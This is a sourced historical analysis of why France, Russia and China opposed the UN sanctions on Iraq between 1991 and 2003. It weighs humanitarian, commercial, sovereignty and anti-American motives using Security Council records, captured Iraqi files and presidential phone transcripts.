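The Soviet remark suggests a commercial interest three years before the split. France and China seem to have been more interested in relief for civilians, though China was also worried about sovereignty. But the United States and Britain voted for the same resolution, so the vote alone is not evidence that France or China had a special concern for civilians. The French wish for tight controls is better evidence, because it was bound to annoy the Iraqi government, which owed France a great deal of money.

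Iraq's ambassador, Abdul Amir al-Anbari, had told the Council that Iraq was willing to sell its oil to the permanent members and buy its food and medicine from them, so that they could see every transaction. This would have given all five a share of the business, but they still passed the resolution.

The Council's offer was much less generous than the one Sadruddin had recommended. James Fine, writing for MERIP in 1992, calculated that it left $930 million for relief over six months after deductions for compensation and UN costs, a monthly rate 23 percent of what the mission had requested. Global Policy Forum put the amount left for relief at about $1.1 billion. Sadruddin's staff had also suggested putting the money in a restricted account in the name of Iraq's oil company, with UN approval for every payment. The Council insisted on its own account, which Fine thought added no real security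 and needlessly made Iraqi sovereignty an issue.

Iraqi officials had told the UN in July that they would accept Sadruddin's plan, but they rejected the Council's. Fine reported that UN officials believed the United States had designed the offer to be refused, so that Iraq would be blamed for the suffering that followed. This account of American intentions is second-hand and comes from a critic of American policy. If it is right, France and the Soviet Union backed an offer designed to be refused, perhaps because they thought the United States would block any better one.

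But Iraq could have accepted the money while still objecting to the terms. Zimbabwe's delegate disliked the intrusion on Iraqi sovereignty but voted for the resolution because he thought the Council should not miss any chance to relieve suffering. Iraq held out for almost five years. The Congressional Research Service (2004) attributes its acceptance in 1996 to fear of unrest as living standards fell.

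### Holds on civilian goods

Global Policy Forum wrote that the United States was responsible for almost all the holds on contracts under the Oil-for-Food Programme. Before the Programme, American officials had blocked shoe soles and textiles but allowed shoes and finished clothes, on the theory that the materials would help Iraqi industry.

Peter Hain, a British foreign office minister, told Parliament that about $2.2 billion of contracts were on hold in early November 2000, $0.3 billion of them at Britain's request (Hansard, 2000). By July 2002 the total had reached $5 billion, according to The Nation's *UN Oil for Food 'Scandal'*. That was equal to about a seventh of all the contracts the UN had approved by then. The holds often blocked equipment for water and electricity, which delayed the repairs that Ahtisaari and Sadruddin had called urgent in 1991.

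France, Russia and China were therefore right that Washington was keeping civilian goods out of Iraq. But their own companies were selling many of those goods, which makes their motives hard to work out. Concern for either Iraqi patients or their own exporters would have been enough to make them demand an end to the holds.

Kickbacks are a better test of whether the three governments acted out of humanitarian concern. Iraq had suppliers add 5 to 10 percent to their prices and pay the extra back to the regime, which took money that should have bought relief. UN staff warned the 661 Committee more than seventy times about suspicious prices. The Nation points out that the United States never blocked a contract on these grounds. France, Russia and China reviewed the same contracts and had the same power to block them. Doing so would have protected the relief fund, but suppliers would have lost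 business and the goods would have been delayed. A humanitarian government might have hesitated because of the delay, but it would still have had a strong reason to demand that somebody deal with the kickbacks.

Iraq also caused delays. Hain said that Iraqi bureaucracy was holding up $1.1 billion of goods the Committee had already approved, half the value of all the goods on hold. He was defending British policy, but Global Policy Forum, a critic of that policy, also listed slow payments, delayed visas and poor management among Iraq's failings.

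### Aid to Iraqis and pressure on Baghdad

Giving aid would have been a more costly sign of concern than speeches or votes. Iraq paid for everything under the Oil-for-Food Programme, so the programme was not aid. By July 1991 a UN appeal for Iraq, Kuwait and the border areas had raised only about $210 million from all donors, most of it for refugees. That total does not show what each of the three governments gave, so we can't judge from it whether any of them was generous.

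Small donations would not prove that a government was indifferent to civilian suffering. Sadruddin had argued that Iraq should pay for its own relief, and a government that agreed with him could sensibly push for oil sales instead of donating. Russia also could not afford to give much for most of the decade.

France did take one early initiative that offered it little commercial reward. In April 1991 it raised the alarm about Kurds and others fleeing Saddam's army. This led to Resolution 688, in which the Council demanded that Iraq stop repressing its people. China abstained, so despite its concern for Iraqi civilians, it was evidently unwilling to tell the Iraqi government how to treat them.

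France, China and the Soviet Union would have given up very little by pressing Baghdad to accept relief. Iraq's prime minister had already rejected Resolution 706 by the time the Council voted. Austria's ambassador urged Iraq to reconsider in his speech, but the French, Chinese and Soviet speakers did not. All three governments supported the improved offer of 1995, but by then they were also calling for the oil embargo to be eased. This may have encouraged Iraq to wait for something better than relief. Iraq also had its own reasons for waiting, so it is hard to say how much difference these calls made.

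### How strong is the humanitarian explanation?

The best argument that the humanitarian objections were sincere is that governments with no great stake in Iraq shared them. Canada, Brazil, Slovenia and other elected members of the Security Council also concluded that the sanctions were hurting the wrong people. In October 1998 the chairmen of the Council's sanctions committees, all from elected members, called for regular checks on humanitarian effects, clear conditions for lifting sanctions, and measures aimed at leaders instead of whole populations. France and China had supported relief since 1991, when they had little to gain from it, and France later used its bargaining power to win faster approval for food, medicine and school supplies.

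The same comparison also counts against the three governments. Resolution 1284 removed the limit on oil sales but included neither the humanitarian checks nor the targeted measures that Canada, Brazil, Slovenia and Argentina had wanted. All four were disappointed but voted for it, while France, Russia and China abstained. The three had also abstained in 1997 when the Council proposed a targeted measure, a travel ban on Iraqi officials, and they supported it only after Iraq ordered the American inspectors to leave. Their abstentions suggest that something besides civilian welfare decided their votes, although they did not keep any food out of Iraq.

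From the mid-1990s the three governments directed most of their complaints at Washington and few at Baghdad, although Iraq had turned down relief for years, skimmed money from the Oil-for-Food Programme and left approved goods undelivered. This is a more serious problem for the view that the three governments were concerned mainly about hunger and disease, because they should then have been angry at anyone who made either worse.

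It was reasonable for the Council's members to argue with the United States rather than with Saddam. The United States could end the sanctions by changing its mind, while Saddam had shown many times that he would not be shamed into anything. The United States was also acting in the Council's name, and the members were responsible for the Council's measures in a way that they were not responsible for Saddam's.

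The reply works better for Canada than for France, Russia or China. Iraq wanted their votes and was steering billions of dollars in trade toward them, so they had more influence in Baghdad than almost anyone else. They could have made their support conditional on Iraq ordering more medicine or clearing its warehouses. France had shown in 1991 that it could defend Iraqi civilians and denounce their government in the same speech. Any pressure the three governments continued to put on Iraq after that was mostly private.

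## Iraqi records, diplomatic archives and private conversations

In the Security Council, France, Russia and China mostly criticized the United States and were lenient toward Iraq. Private records can show whether they behaved differently or gave other reasons out of public view. Since 2003 historians have gained access to Iraqi files that the occupying forces captured, some French archives, and American notes of phone calls between presidents. Historians can learn a good deal from these sources about France, something about Russia and very little about China.

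### Iraq's campaign against the sanctions

The captured files include the archive of Iraq's ruling Baath Party, which Samuel Helfont used for *The Gulf War's Afterlife* and his 2023 book, *Iraq Against the World*. He found that at the end of 1991 Saddam Hussein convened a committee to break up the international alliance against Iraq. Its members were senior officials from the foreign ministry, the party, the intelligence service, the health ministry and the ministry of culture and information.

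The committee ran influence operations that the Iraqis called *taharruk*, or "movement". They began with moral arguments about civilian suffering, meant to create public pressure in countries that mattered to Iraq, such as Council members. Iraq then combined that pressure with economic and political inducements. Party members abroad often worked through groups that hid their connection to Baghdad, because people who despised Saddam might still help a charity for Iraqi children. They courted students, pacifists, Islamists and conservative isolationists.

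The Duelfer report (Iraq Survey Group, 2004) described the same combination. Charles Duelfer, an American official, led the American, British and Australian team that looked for banned weapons after the invasion. He wrote that Saddam called the sanctions immoral while giving oil allocations to prominent people who supported Iraq, and that this provided them with "a moral rationalization" for their friendship. Duelfer also thought Saddam had refused for years to sell oil for food because he feared that relief would weaken the pressure to lift the sanctions altogether.

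Helfont considers it difficult, and maybe impossible, to separate the campaign's effects from other causes, and he does not claim that it decided French or Russian policy. Governments would probably have tired of the sanctions and come to resent American policy anyway, and the most successful Iraqi operations reinforced existing trends. Marc Lynch, who reviewed the book in his newsletter, abuaardvark, and has worked in the same archive, compares the problem to Russian interference in the 2016 American election, where the operators' own documents would show what they tried to do but not whether they changed the result. Researchers also have only part of the Iraqi archive.

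The campaign did not work quickly. In March 1992, when Iraq already owed France and Russia billions of dollars, the French ambassador told the Council that his government could not accept any easing of the sanctions, and the Russian ambassador said Iraq must "immediately and fully" meet all of the Council's demands. Both statements appear in Helfont's paper *Ba'thist Iraq at the End of History*.

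Iraq ran a similar campaign in the United States, where party members organized demonstrations and fed stories to sympathetic journalists. In February 1998 a hostile crowd at Ohio State University repeatedly interrupted three of President Bill Clinton's most senior officials as they defended his Iraq policy on television. The policy did not change, so publicity about Iraqi suffering was not enough to move a government with strong reasons to keep the sanctions.

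### How Baghdad saw France

In December 1991 Tariq Aziz wrote in an internal memo that Iraq had no chance of influencing the American government, but that conditions in France were perhaps "more favorable". Three years later, a group that secretly worked for Iraq wrote to both Clinton and the French president, François Mitterrand, about the humanitarian crisis. Clinton replied curtly that the sanctions had to stay. Mitterrand promised no change of policy but wrote that the information had greatly affected him, and officials in Baghdad noted his "positive response". By then France had been dissenting openly for months, so the letter cannot have started its dissent. Mitterrand may have been sincere or just polite.

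According to a Baath Party memo from July 2001, French foreign ministry officials had privately told Iraqi visitors that they were "working hard to lift the sanctions", whatever happened in the Council. The memo came from the party's office for students and youth, so it records the French remarks as the Iraqi visitors reported them to their superiors. Duelfer warned that the people around Saddam survived by guessing what he wanted and giving it to him. French diplomats also had reason to tell Iraqi guests that France was on their side.

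The Duelfer report's chapter *Regime Finance and Procurement* describes Iraqi plans to influence France. Iraqi intelligence proposed inviting French delegations to Baghdad, enlarging the embassy in Paris and doing economic favors for diplomats and for people with access to French leaders. It also considered financing a candidate in a French presidential election. In May 2002 Iraqi intelligence told Saddam that a French member of parliament had promised that France would veto any American decision to attack, though a single legislator had no power to promise this.

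The Iraqi foreign ministry concluded that France supported Iraq at the UN mainly for economic reasons, and Aziz added that French oil companies wanted two large contracts. This is the clearest endorsement of the commercial explanation in the private records, and it came from officials who had dealt with the French for years. But those officials were also awarding the contracts, a policy that made sense only if money bought support. Their conclusion is therefore better evidence of why Iraq kept spending than of what French leaders were thinking.

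Aziz, then in American custody, also told the investigators that the French people to whom he had given oil understood they were to work against the sanctions or oppose American initiatives in the Council. The Iraq Survey Group cautioned that detainees feared prosecution and shaped their stories accordingly, and that they could discuss the questions with one another. A captured intelligence report from 1992, which seems harder to discount, records an Iraqi payment of $1 million to the French Socialist Party in 1988. If Iraq did pay, it gained little, because a Socialist government sent French forces to fight Iraq in 1991.

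The investigators worked for three governments that had invaded Iraq, and they were writing about officials from countries that had opposed the invasion. They named French and Russian recipients of oil but withheld the names of two Americans and one Briton, citing privacy laws, according to The New York Sun's *Quai d'Orsay 'Astonished' at U.S. Report*. The French ambassador to the UN called the allegations "unacceptable". Withholding those names made the list look more damning for France and Russia than it should have.

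But the investigators were more careful than many of the people who later cited them. They wrote that they had no mandate or means to investigate anyone outside Iraq, and that the evidence often did not show that a foreign official had accepted an Iraqi offer. They named one businessman whom the Iraqis believed to be a channel to President Jacques Chirac, but said they had not confirmed this. Paul Volcker's UN inquiry later found much the same pattern of oil allocations, but neither inquiry found that the oil had changed French policy.

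### What Chirac told Clinton

Chirac's phone calls with Clinton show his reasoning more clearly. The White House's *Telcon with French President Chirac* (1998) is a near-verbatim record of a conversation on 30 January 1998, when Iraq was keeping inspectors out of some sites. Clinton asked Chirac to support military action if it became necessary. Chirac doubted that it would help. He said bombing would rally Iraqis and other Arabs around Saddam and give him an excuse to expel the inspectors. He added that it would kill civilians, when the embargo had already claimed many victims, including children without food or medicine.

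Toward the end of the call he suggested doubling the oil that Iraq could sell to pay for relief. He called the suffering "really inhuman" and said it was not proper for civilized nations. No French voter or Iraqi official was listening, so we can't dismiss his remarks as a performance for either. They are some of the best evidence that humanitarian concern influenced French policy.

The conversation is still not strong evidence that concern for Iraqi children explains why France opposed the sanctions. Chirac was also thinking about reputation, since he complained that international public opinion was blaming their governments for the suffering. French companies also stood to gain from larger oil sales. Clinton immediately agreed to support the increase regardless of how the crisis ended, saying he had data showing that Iraqi children were not getting enough nutrition. The two men disagreed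 about force and how to word a resolution.

Chirac wanted a text that Russia and China could accept, because a divided Council would be "a big victory for Saddam Hussein". He proposed replacing "material breach", a legal term for a violation serious enough to justify renewed military action, with other words that had the same meaning. He offered to put "friendly pressure" on the Russians.

On 23 February, after UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan reached his agreement in Baghdad, Chirac congratulated Clinton on his firmness and conceded that pressure had worked. According to the White House's *Telcon with President Chirac of France* (1998), he favored a British phrase, "the most serious consequences". He had already told Saddam that the wording made no difference and that a strike would follow if Iraq did not comply fully, and he offered to repeat this in public. Clinton said that France and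 Russia had been firm in private while opposing force in public.

This changes how we should read the Council's argument that month over "automaticity", which in public was about whether the United States could attack without coming back for approval. Chirac said privately that world opinion had trouble accepting anything automatic and that the British phrase was more diplomatic. He did not ask Clinton to promise another vote before a strike. If he meant what he said, French policy in early 1998 had less to do with resisting unilateral force than the public debate suggested. He may have been flattering Clinton, since he wanted a compromise on the wording, but his private position fits the mild French reaction to the bombing that December. The White House's *Memorandum of Telephone Conversation* (1998) records that he telephoned Clinton the day after the bombing began and opened by congratulating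 him on a trip to Israel and sympathizing over the "ridiculous test" of impeachment.

Chirac later lost confidence in pressure. On 4 November 1998, a few days after Iraq ended all cooperation with the inspectors, he told Clinton, "I'm afraid we are working here with an unarmed gun." He thought Saddam regained control over Iraqis by posing as a martyr, so punishing Iraq made him stronger. His argument that the policy was failing supports the possibility that France opposed the sanctions partly because its leaders honestly thought sanctions were a bad way to deal with Saddam.

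The historian Frédéric Bozo takes a similar view of French policy. For *A History of the Iraq Crisis*, he used French archives and interviewed former officials in both countries. In a related article that Helfont draws on, Bozo writes that the French thought removing Saddam was neither practical nor authorized by the UN, and that they wanted to offer him a way out of isolation. As the dispute went on, they were "tempted to identify the Iraq problem" with a larger problem of American unilateralism. On this account, the general complaint about American power grew out of a specific disagreement about Iraq. That would explain why France tolerated the bombing of Iraq in 1993 but objected to later bombing.

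French officials had good reason to describe their motives this way after 2003. Investigators had found no weapons stockpiles in Iraq, the occupation was going badly, and prudence and law were more flattering motives than oil. Documents from the time are less affected by hindsight, but a diplomat who wanted to protect a contract might not have written that down, and Chirac would have had no reason to mention French oil companies to an American president. The French and American records support the policy explanation, but they do not show that commerce was unimportant.

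### Yeltsin and the Russian opposition

In 1991 and early 1992, Russia's leaders ignored or deflected a string of Iraqi invitations, although Iraq's debt to Russia gave them a reason to be friendly. Later in 1992, according to the Iraqi ambassador in Moscow, these rebuffs left Iraq no choice but to court Yeltsin's opponents in parliament. Opposition politicians visited Baghdad and campaigned for an end to the sanctions when they returned.

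The ambassador wrote that wide circles of Russians were beginning to understand Iraq's position. He had reason to exaggerate, since he was describing the results of his own work. Helfont nevertheless thinks that Iraqi party members helped the nationalists and communists turn the humiliation of an old Russian ally into a political issue, which pushed President Boris Yeltsin to defend Iraq. In documents from the time, American officials also stressed domestic pressure as a cause of Russia's growing distance from Washington, but at least one of those documents was mainly about Yugoslavia. The opposition also had many other grievances, including NATO's expansion and the economy's collapse, so Yeltsin might have faced much the same pressure without Iraqi help.

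Still, the order of events suggests that Russian opposition did not begin for purely commercial reasons. Iraq already owed Russia a great deal of money in 1992, when the Russian government was turning Iraqi envoys away. The biggest change over the next two years was in Russian politics. Once the government had changed course, money could have helped keep it on that course, and Helfont believes that Iraq's economic offers almost certainly influenced Russian policy.

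The Iraq Survey Group found that Iraq had made gifts of oil across the Russian political spectrum, but judged that its strategy toward Russia had produced "mixed results" at best. Commercial interests gave Russia a motive to support Iraq, but its political and strategic interests limited that support. This judgment deserves some weight because the American government would have benefited from a simpler story about greed. The report also includes a claim by Saddam's secretary that Iraq arranged to pay a colonel in Russian intelligence $15 million to $20 million. He said the payments started around September 2002, which is too late to explain Russian policy in the 1990s.

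Yeltsin's conversations with Clinton suggest a motive other than trade. According to Savranskaya and Sarotte's *The Clinton-Yeltsin Relationship in Their Own Words* (2018), the Clinton Library released nearly all of its records of these conversations in 2018, after a historian requested them. The two presidents spoke for half an hour on 30 December 1998, two weeks after the air strikes began. In the White House's *Telephone Conversation with Russian President Yeltsin* (1998), Yeltsin began by saying that they needed to discuss the future of relations between their countries. Helfont quotes him as telling Clinton that the stakes were "not just the person of Saddam Hussein" but Russia's relations with the United States.

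The public version was gentler. RFE/RL's *Russia* (1998) reports that a White House spokesman told reporters both men had agreed to keep building the relationship despite their differences over Iraq. Yeltsin's anger was therefore not just for show. He might have talked like this because he felt that Washington had humiliated him, or because he faced furious opponents at home and needed a concession to show them. The remark fits the unilateral-force explanation better than any of the others, but we cannot tell from it how much of the pressure on Yeltsin came from his own convictions.

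Washington's secrecy made the problem worse. On 18 December Clinton told the British prime minister, Tony Blair, that if the Russians knew about American operations in advance, they would probably warn Iraq and put American lives at risk. Keeping the plans from them would damage their trust, but Helfont writes that Clinton usually did so. Russia's complaint that the United States acted without consulting it was accurate. The United States did so partly because it was suspicious of Russia's ties to Baghdad.

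### The thin record on China

Historians have no Chinese archive or set of candid interviews like those Bozo used for France. Helfont follows Iraqi influence operations in France, Russia, the Middle East and the United States, but gives no similar account of China. Iraq's usual methods would have achieved little there, because China, as a one-party state, had no parliamentary opposition to invite to Baghdad and no free press to supply with stories.

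The best evidence of private conversations comes from American investigators, who judged that throughout the 1990s China publicly called for lifting the sanctions "while privately advising Baghdad to strengthen cooperation with the UN". In January 2002 Premier Zhu Rongji reportedly gave Aziz a version of both messages, saying China wanted the sanctions issue settled early and hoped Iraq would cooperate more. The investigators attributed the details to diplomatic and press reports, not captured documents, so the evidence is at best second-hand.

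If the judgment is right, China did quietly put some pressure on Iraq. This fits the sovereignty explanation well, because a government that wants sanctions to end once a state has met its obligations should urge that state to meet them. It also fits a commercial interest in trading with Iraq after the sanctions, but not an interest in prolonging profitable arrangements under them. It gives little support to the humanitarian explanation, since the reported advice was about cooperating with the UN in general, not about delivering food or medicine.

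*Regime Finance and Procurement* adds that Iraq indirectly threatened to end trade with China if China accepted the list of dual-use goods at the center of smart sanctions. China did not veto the list when the Council adopted it in May 2002. Either the threat was vague enough to ignore, or Chinese leaders did not value the trade enough to give in. The second explanation would fit China's small share of Iraqi business.

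Chirac and Clinton also discussed China in January 1998. Clinton doubted that it would veto a tough resolution alone if Russia agreed to it, and Chirac expected China to "remain on the outside" even if Russia agreed. Both evidently thought China disliked American policy but would not fight it alone. In March China voted for the softened text, which was more support than Chirac had predicted. Both men were guessing as outsiders, and neither said what Chinese leaders wanted.

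### Suffering as political room

Helfont's idea that the humanitarian crisis gave Chirac political room could reconcile the explanations. The suffering would then mainly have allowed leaders to act on other motives.

Arab governments, like Yeltsin's, came under pressure from their own people. By the mid-1990s some of their leaders were telling American officials in private that they agreed with American policy but could not risk supporting it openly. In 1996 Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia refused to let the United States use their bases for strikes it had already planned. Public anger over Iraq seems to have moved some of these governments away from what their leaders preferred, whereas in France it let a president do what he was already inclined to do.

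This explanation has two testable implications. It implies that suffering alone would not change a government's policy, and that leaders with other motives would have found it harder to break with Washington if the public had not cared about Iraqis. The American case supports the first. Reports of suffering also reached Americans and angered some of them, but their government had no other reason to give up the sanctions and kept them.

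The second claim is harder to check, because France and Russia never opposed the sanctions at a time when Iraqis weren't suffering. The closest available test is the improvement in supplies after 1997. If suffering gave the two governments political room to oppose the sanctions, relief should have reduced that room, yet they pushed harder in 1999 than they had before. Helfont could fairly answer that political room depends on what voters believe. Exaggerated reports of child deaths had been circulating for years, and Iraq was spreading them.

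Helfont's argument about domestic politics explains much less about China than about France or Russia. China's leaders did not have to win elections, and they had been calling for looser sanctions since 1991. Reports of suffering may have made their position easier to defend abroad.

Even where the argument works, it explains how a government could talk about dying children, benefit from pointing to them, and still act largely for some other reason, but it doesn't identify that reason. For France, Helfont mentions resistance to American dominance, doubts about the policy and Iraqi inducements. Of these motives, Chirac's calls to Clinton most directly support doubts about the policy, but he could have made the same arguments if he had also wanted oil contracts. As long as more oil sales meant both more food for Iraqis and more business for French companies, he never had to choose between the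 two.

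## Two episodes in which trade and civilian relief pulled apart, 2001–2003

For most of the 1990s, loosening the sanctions seemed likely to help both Iraqi civilians and companies that wanted to trade with Iraq. In 2001 Britain and the United States proposed a reform that would have let in far more civilian goods, but Iraq threatened to take business away from countries that supported it, so France, Russia and China had to weigh civilian relief against trade. In 2003, after the overthrow of Saddam Hussein, the United States asked the Security Council to end the sanctions, and France and Russia hesitated. These two episodes are the closest we have to an experiment on the three governments' motives, although other things changed at the same time.

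### What the 2001 draft would have changed

Britain submitted its first draft, which it had worked on with the United States, on 21 May 2001. Iraq could already import food and some supplies for health, farming and infrastructure fairly easily. Most other civilian goods still needed the 661 Committee's approval, and the draft would let them through by default. In the 20 June version, which the British campaign group CASI (2001) obtained and published, the only civilian goods that would go to the Committee were those on a Goods Review List of items with possible military uses.

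The draft was also meant to cut off Iraq's illegal income. The Arms Control Association's *UK, Russia Issue Draft Proposals To Revamp Iraqi Sanctions Regime* put Iraq's earnings from oil smuggling and surcharges at $2 billion to $3 billion a year. Under the June version, Iraq's neighbors could import up to 150,000 barrels of its oil a day if they paid in goods or into supervised accounts, and the UN would help monitor the borders. Other buyers would have to be on a UN list of companies with a proven record of legitimate oil trading. This requirement would have made business harder for the obscure middlemen, many of them Russian, who were paying Iraq's surcharges.

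It is unclear how much the reform would have helped civilians. In June 2001 about $3 billion of contracts were on hold, and the new rules would have released the goods in them that were not on the list. But the French ambassador, Jean-David Levitte, told the Council on 26 June that freer trade would not revive the economy enough to end the humanitarian crisis. He also wanted foreign investment, according to the United Nations summary of the debate.

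Iraq could also make the reform worthless by refusing to sell oil. It stopped selling oil under the Oil-for-Food Programme on 4 June, after the Council agreed to work on the plan, and resumed on 10 July. Iraq had sold about $18 billion of oil the previous year, so at that rate the stoppage cost about $1.8 billion in sales, of which about $1.3 billion would have gone to relief. Norway's ambassador pointed out that $2.2 billion of relief money was already unused, so a short stoppage did not have to interrupt supplies, though a longer one would have. A government that cared about Iraqi civilians could therefore have opposed the draft for fear that Iraq would carry out its threat.

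Sergey Lavrov, the Russian ambassador, objected that Iraq had not consented. He presented this as a matter of sovereignty and did not argue that Iraqis would lose relief.

### Russia's refusal

Russia had proposed a different approach before it saw the British draft. The United Nations' *Letter dated 3 April 2001 from the Permanent Representative* (2001) contains a Russian foreign ministry plan to suspend and then lift the sanctions in exchange for renewed weapons monitoring. In early June, *Russia Questioning Premise of New Iraqi Proposals* (Leopold, 2001) reported Lavrov's complaint that the British draft did not settle how the Council would suspend the sanctions.

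Over the weekend of 23–24 June, the Russian foreign minister, Igor Ivanov, wrote to the American secretary of state, Colin Powell. He called the plan "a major threat to Russian trade and economic interests in Iraq", according to press reports quoted by the Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, and added, "We cannot allow it to pass." Ivanov did not use the word "veto", but diplomats told Reuters that he clearly meant one (Woodall, 2001, *Russia Said to Block US-British Plan on Iraq*). A veto would have been the first of a resolution on the Iraqi sanctions dispute.

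On 25 June Russian lawmakers and oil companies appealed to President Vladimir Putin, saying the British plan would force Russian companies "to totally end their activities on the Iraq market". The Jamestown Foundation's *Moscow Nixes British-U.S. “Smart Sanctions” Plan* also describes a longer-term fear that if the reform made the sanctions more acceptable, the Council might keep them indefinitely, and Russian companies would never be able to use their contracts to develop Iraqi oil fields.

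The next day Russia proposed its own resolution, which CASI's *Draft Resolution on Iraq* (2001) reproduces. It would have suspended the trade bans once inspectors had set up a reinforced monitoring system in Iraq. If Iraq then stopped cooperating, the Council would have considered whether to end the suspension. Unlike a suspension under Resolution 1284, which would lapse unless the Council renewed it, this one would apparently have lasted until the Council voted to end it, so Russia could have used its veto to keep the sanctions suspended.

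The Russian draft fits the sovereignty explanation well, since it gave Iraq defined tasks and a way to end the sanctions. It also repeated Iraq's duty to repay its foreign debt, which the Russians did not need to mention because it was already in Resolution 687. The draft's weakness for civilians was that the main relief depended on the return of inspectors, whom Iraq refused to admit. The British draft offered more imports without waiting for inspections.

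Russia blocked the reform, though it could have abstained, as it had in 1999, and kept arguing for a way out of the sanctions. On 3 July the Council unanimously extended the old Oil-for-Food rules for five months, and CASI noted that the Council had shelved even the uncontroversial improvements. This seriously weakens the humanitarian explanation of Russian policy. To block the reform for humanitarian reasons, Russia would have had to believe that the new rules would leave civilians worse off, but most of its objections were about other things.

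### Sawers and Greenstock on Russia's motive

The British officials Sir John Sawers and Sir Jeremy Greenstock disagreed about why Russia refused. Sawers told the Iraq Inquiry that Iraq had threatened to cut off all of Russia's contracts if Russia accepted the change, and that the Russians were "fairly open with us about that". Greenstock said that Russia saw the new draft as one-sided because it offered Iraq no "stepping stones" out of the sanctions, whereas Resolution 1284 had at least been comprehensive.

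In 2001 Greenstock had sounded more like Sawers. On 26 June he told the Council that nobody should let "national economic self-interest" hold up help for Iraqis, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Blocks Reform of Iraq Sanctions Regime* (2001). He was trying to embarrass Russia into agreeing, so his testimony eight years later may be closer to what he thought, though he may have believed both explanations.

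The accounts overlap because Russian companies stood to gain if the sanctions ended. By early 2002 Iraq was promising them $40 billion of development work, and Agence France Presse's *US Team In Russia For Talks On Iraqi Sanctions* (2002) pointed out that Russia could not benefit from the most lucrative deals until the sanctions ended. A Russian demand for a way to end the sanctions therefore does not by itself favor Greenstock's account.

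The terms Russia later accepted are more informative. It would support Sawers's account if Russia agreed once its contracts were safe, and Greenstock's if Russia agreed only when the terms for suspending sanctions were clear. Greenstock's account would also gain support if Russia was already demanding a way to end the sanctions before Iraq threatened its trade. Russia had made such demands since at least 1999, but it is not clear when Iraq's threats began, so this part of the test is inconclusive.

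### China and the release of held contracts

The American power to place holds on contracts also gave Washington something to offer. If China or Russia supported the reform, the United States could release business that it had blocked. These were the main releases during the negotiations:

| Date | What the United States released or promised | What happened in the negotiations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June 2001 | 410 contracts worth $703.5 million, for companies from several countries | Russia dropped its objection to a one-month extension that committed the Council to discuss reform |
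| Week of 25 June 2001 | About $80 million of Chinese contracts | China agreed to the Goods Review List, announced on 29 June |
| 9 January 2002 | A Russian contract worth $147 million, with $60 million more promised | Russia and the United States were negotiating over the list |
| 27–28 March 2002 | Over $700 million of Russian contracts promised | Russia agreed to the list in outline |

The figure for 1 June comes from the United Nations. Press reports put it at $800 million, including more than $200 million for companies from Russia, China, France and Tunisia.

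Colum Lynch reported the release of Chinese contracts that the United States had put on hold in *Trade Deal Won Chinese Support of U.S. Policy on Iraq* (Washington Post, 2001), drawing on diplomats and internal UN records. On 28 June the United States lifted holds on nine contracts worth nearly $60 million, after releasing another $20 million earlier that week. The largest contract was for $28 million of mobile telephone equipment from Huawei, which the Pentagon accused of helping Iraq's air defenses with fiber-optic cable. China denied the accusation.

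After the agreement on the list, China's deputy ambassador said that the United States had "promised to take care of some of our concerns". An American official denied a quid pro quo, but said Washington wanted to show China and others that its behavior would change. Given the timing, the releases and the agreement were very likely related.

But the $80 million in contracts does not fully explain China's support. China had also won a much shorter list, partly by removing computers and telecommunications equipment that its companies wanted to sell. Wagner reported that Chinese diplomats were proposing amendments and working constructively on the British draft, and that China apparently did not oppose the reform in principle. The contracts may have been enough to settle a dispute that China did not care much about.

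China had not agreed to the whole British draft either. Its ambassador, Wang Yingfan, told the Council on 26 June that new arrangements must not perpetuate the sanctions. He also wanted foreign investment and an end to the bombing and the no-fly zones. Three days later China accepted the list without securing a way to end the sanctions. This counts somewhat against the sovereignty explanation, but the sanctions already had no end date, and the list would have loosened them. A government that disliked open-ended sanctions could reasonably prefer milder ones.

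The releases weakened the policy they were meant to rescue. Either the holds had kept dangerous equipment out of Iraq and Washington was giving up some of that protection to win votes, or the goods were harmless and Washington had blocked civilian trade for no good reason. One released contract was for $34,000 of cable that the United States had blocked because it might be used in biological or chemical weapons. American officials said that experts had assessed the risks before approving the Huawei deal.

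### France and the price of disagreeing with Iraq

France accepted most of the reform and proposed changes that would have helped both Iraq's economy and French companies. CASI's *France's Second Draft Resolution for the UN Security Council* (2001) shows that by 19 June France and Britain both wanted to free civilian goods that were not on the list. Unlike Britain, France also wanted to allow foreign investment in Iraq's oil industry and let Jordan keep buying Iraqi oil outside UN control.

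Levitte's argument for investment was reasonable, since a country living on imports does not have a functioning economy. But French oil companies had spent years negotiating for Iraqi fields, so his request does not show whether France's motives were humanitarian or commercial. France's agreement to the list is better evidence of its motives, because Iraq had already shown that it would punish France for opposing Iraqi wishes.

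Colum Lynch (2001), in *Iraq Uses Its Buying Power As Leverage*, found in confidential UN records that Iraq's purchases of French goods under the Programme fell from $616 million in the first half of 2000 to $310 million in the second. The cut came at least five months before the British draft, so it could not have been retaliation for French support for smart sanctions. Lynch attributed it to France's training of UN weapons inspectors and its opposition to the illegal oil surcharges.

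Iraq's ambassador to the UN, Mohammed Douri, explained the policy openly: "Politics is about interests. Politics is not about morals." He said France would benefit if it took a "positive position" in the Council. France could therefore expect to lose more business by supporting the list, but it supported it anyway.

France had less trade to lose than in early 2000, but $310 million in six months was still above the average rate of French sales to Iraq over the whole Programme. France seems to have put some value on relief and effective arms control beyond what its exporters could earn. It also valued good relations with Washington, and we cannot tell from these episodes how much each reason mattered.

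The Netherlands shows that a government could want Iraqi contracts and still support most of American policy. Dutch exports to Iraq had also fallen after the government backed an American plan for inspectors, and in 2001 it too was pressing the Council to allow investment in Iraqi oil, which would have benefited Royal Dutch/Shell.

### How Russia came to accept Resolution 1409

Blocking the reform was good for Russian business. Over the following six months, Russian companies signed more than $1.4 billion of contracts under the Programme and overtook their French and Egyptian competitors, according to *Russia is Top Iraqi Importer* (Lynch, 2002). The total value of their contracts passed $4 billion, though they probably did not deliver all the goods.

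Relations between Russia and the United States improved after the September 2001 attacks, but Russia did not immediately change its position on Iraq. The Jamestown Foundation's *Russia and U.S. Stay Deadlocked on “Smart Sanctions” Plan* (2001) reported that Powell telephoned Ivanov on 26 November and failed to win his support. Three days later Russia accepted a compromise, Resolution 1382, in which the Council unanimously extended the old rules for six months and agreed to introduce a Goods Review List on 30 May 2002, subject to further changes.

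Washington then began to release Russian contracts that had been on hold. In December it promised to release more than $200 million worth, which matches the $147 million deal it released on 9 January plus the $60 million it said would follow. A Council diplomat told Lynch that the Americans would reward Russia for accepting the list and that the Iraqis would probably punish Russia for it.

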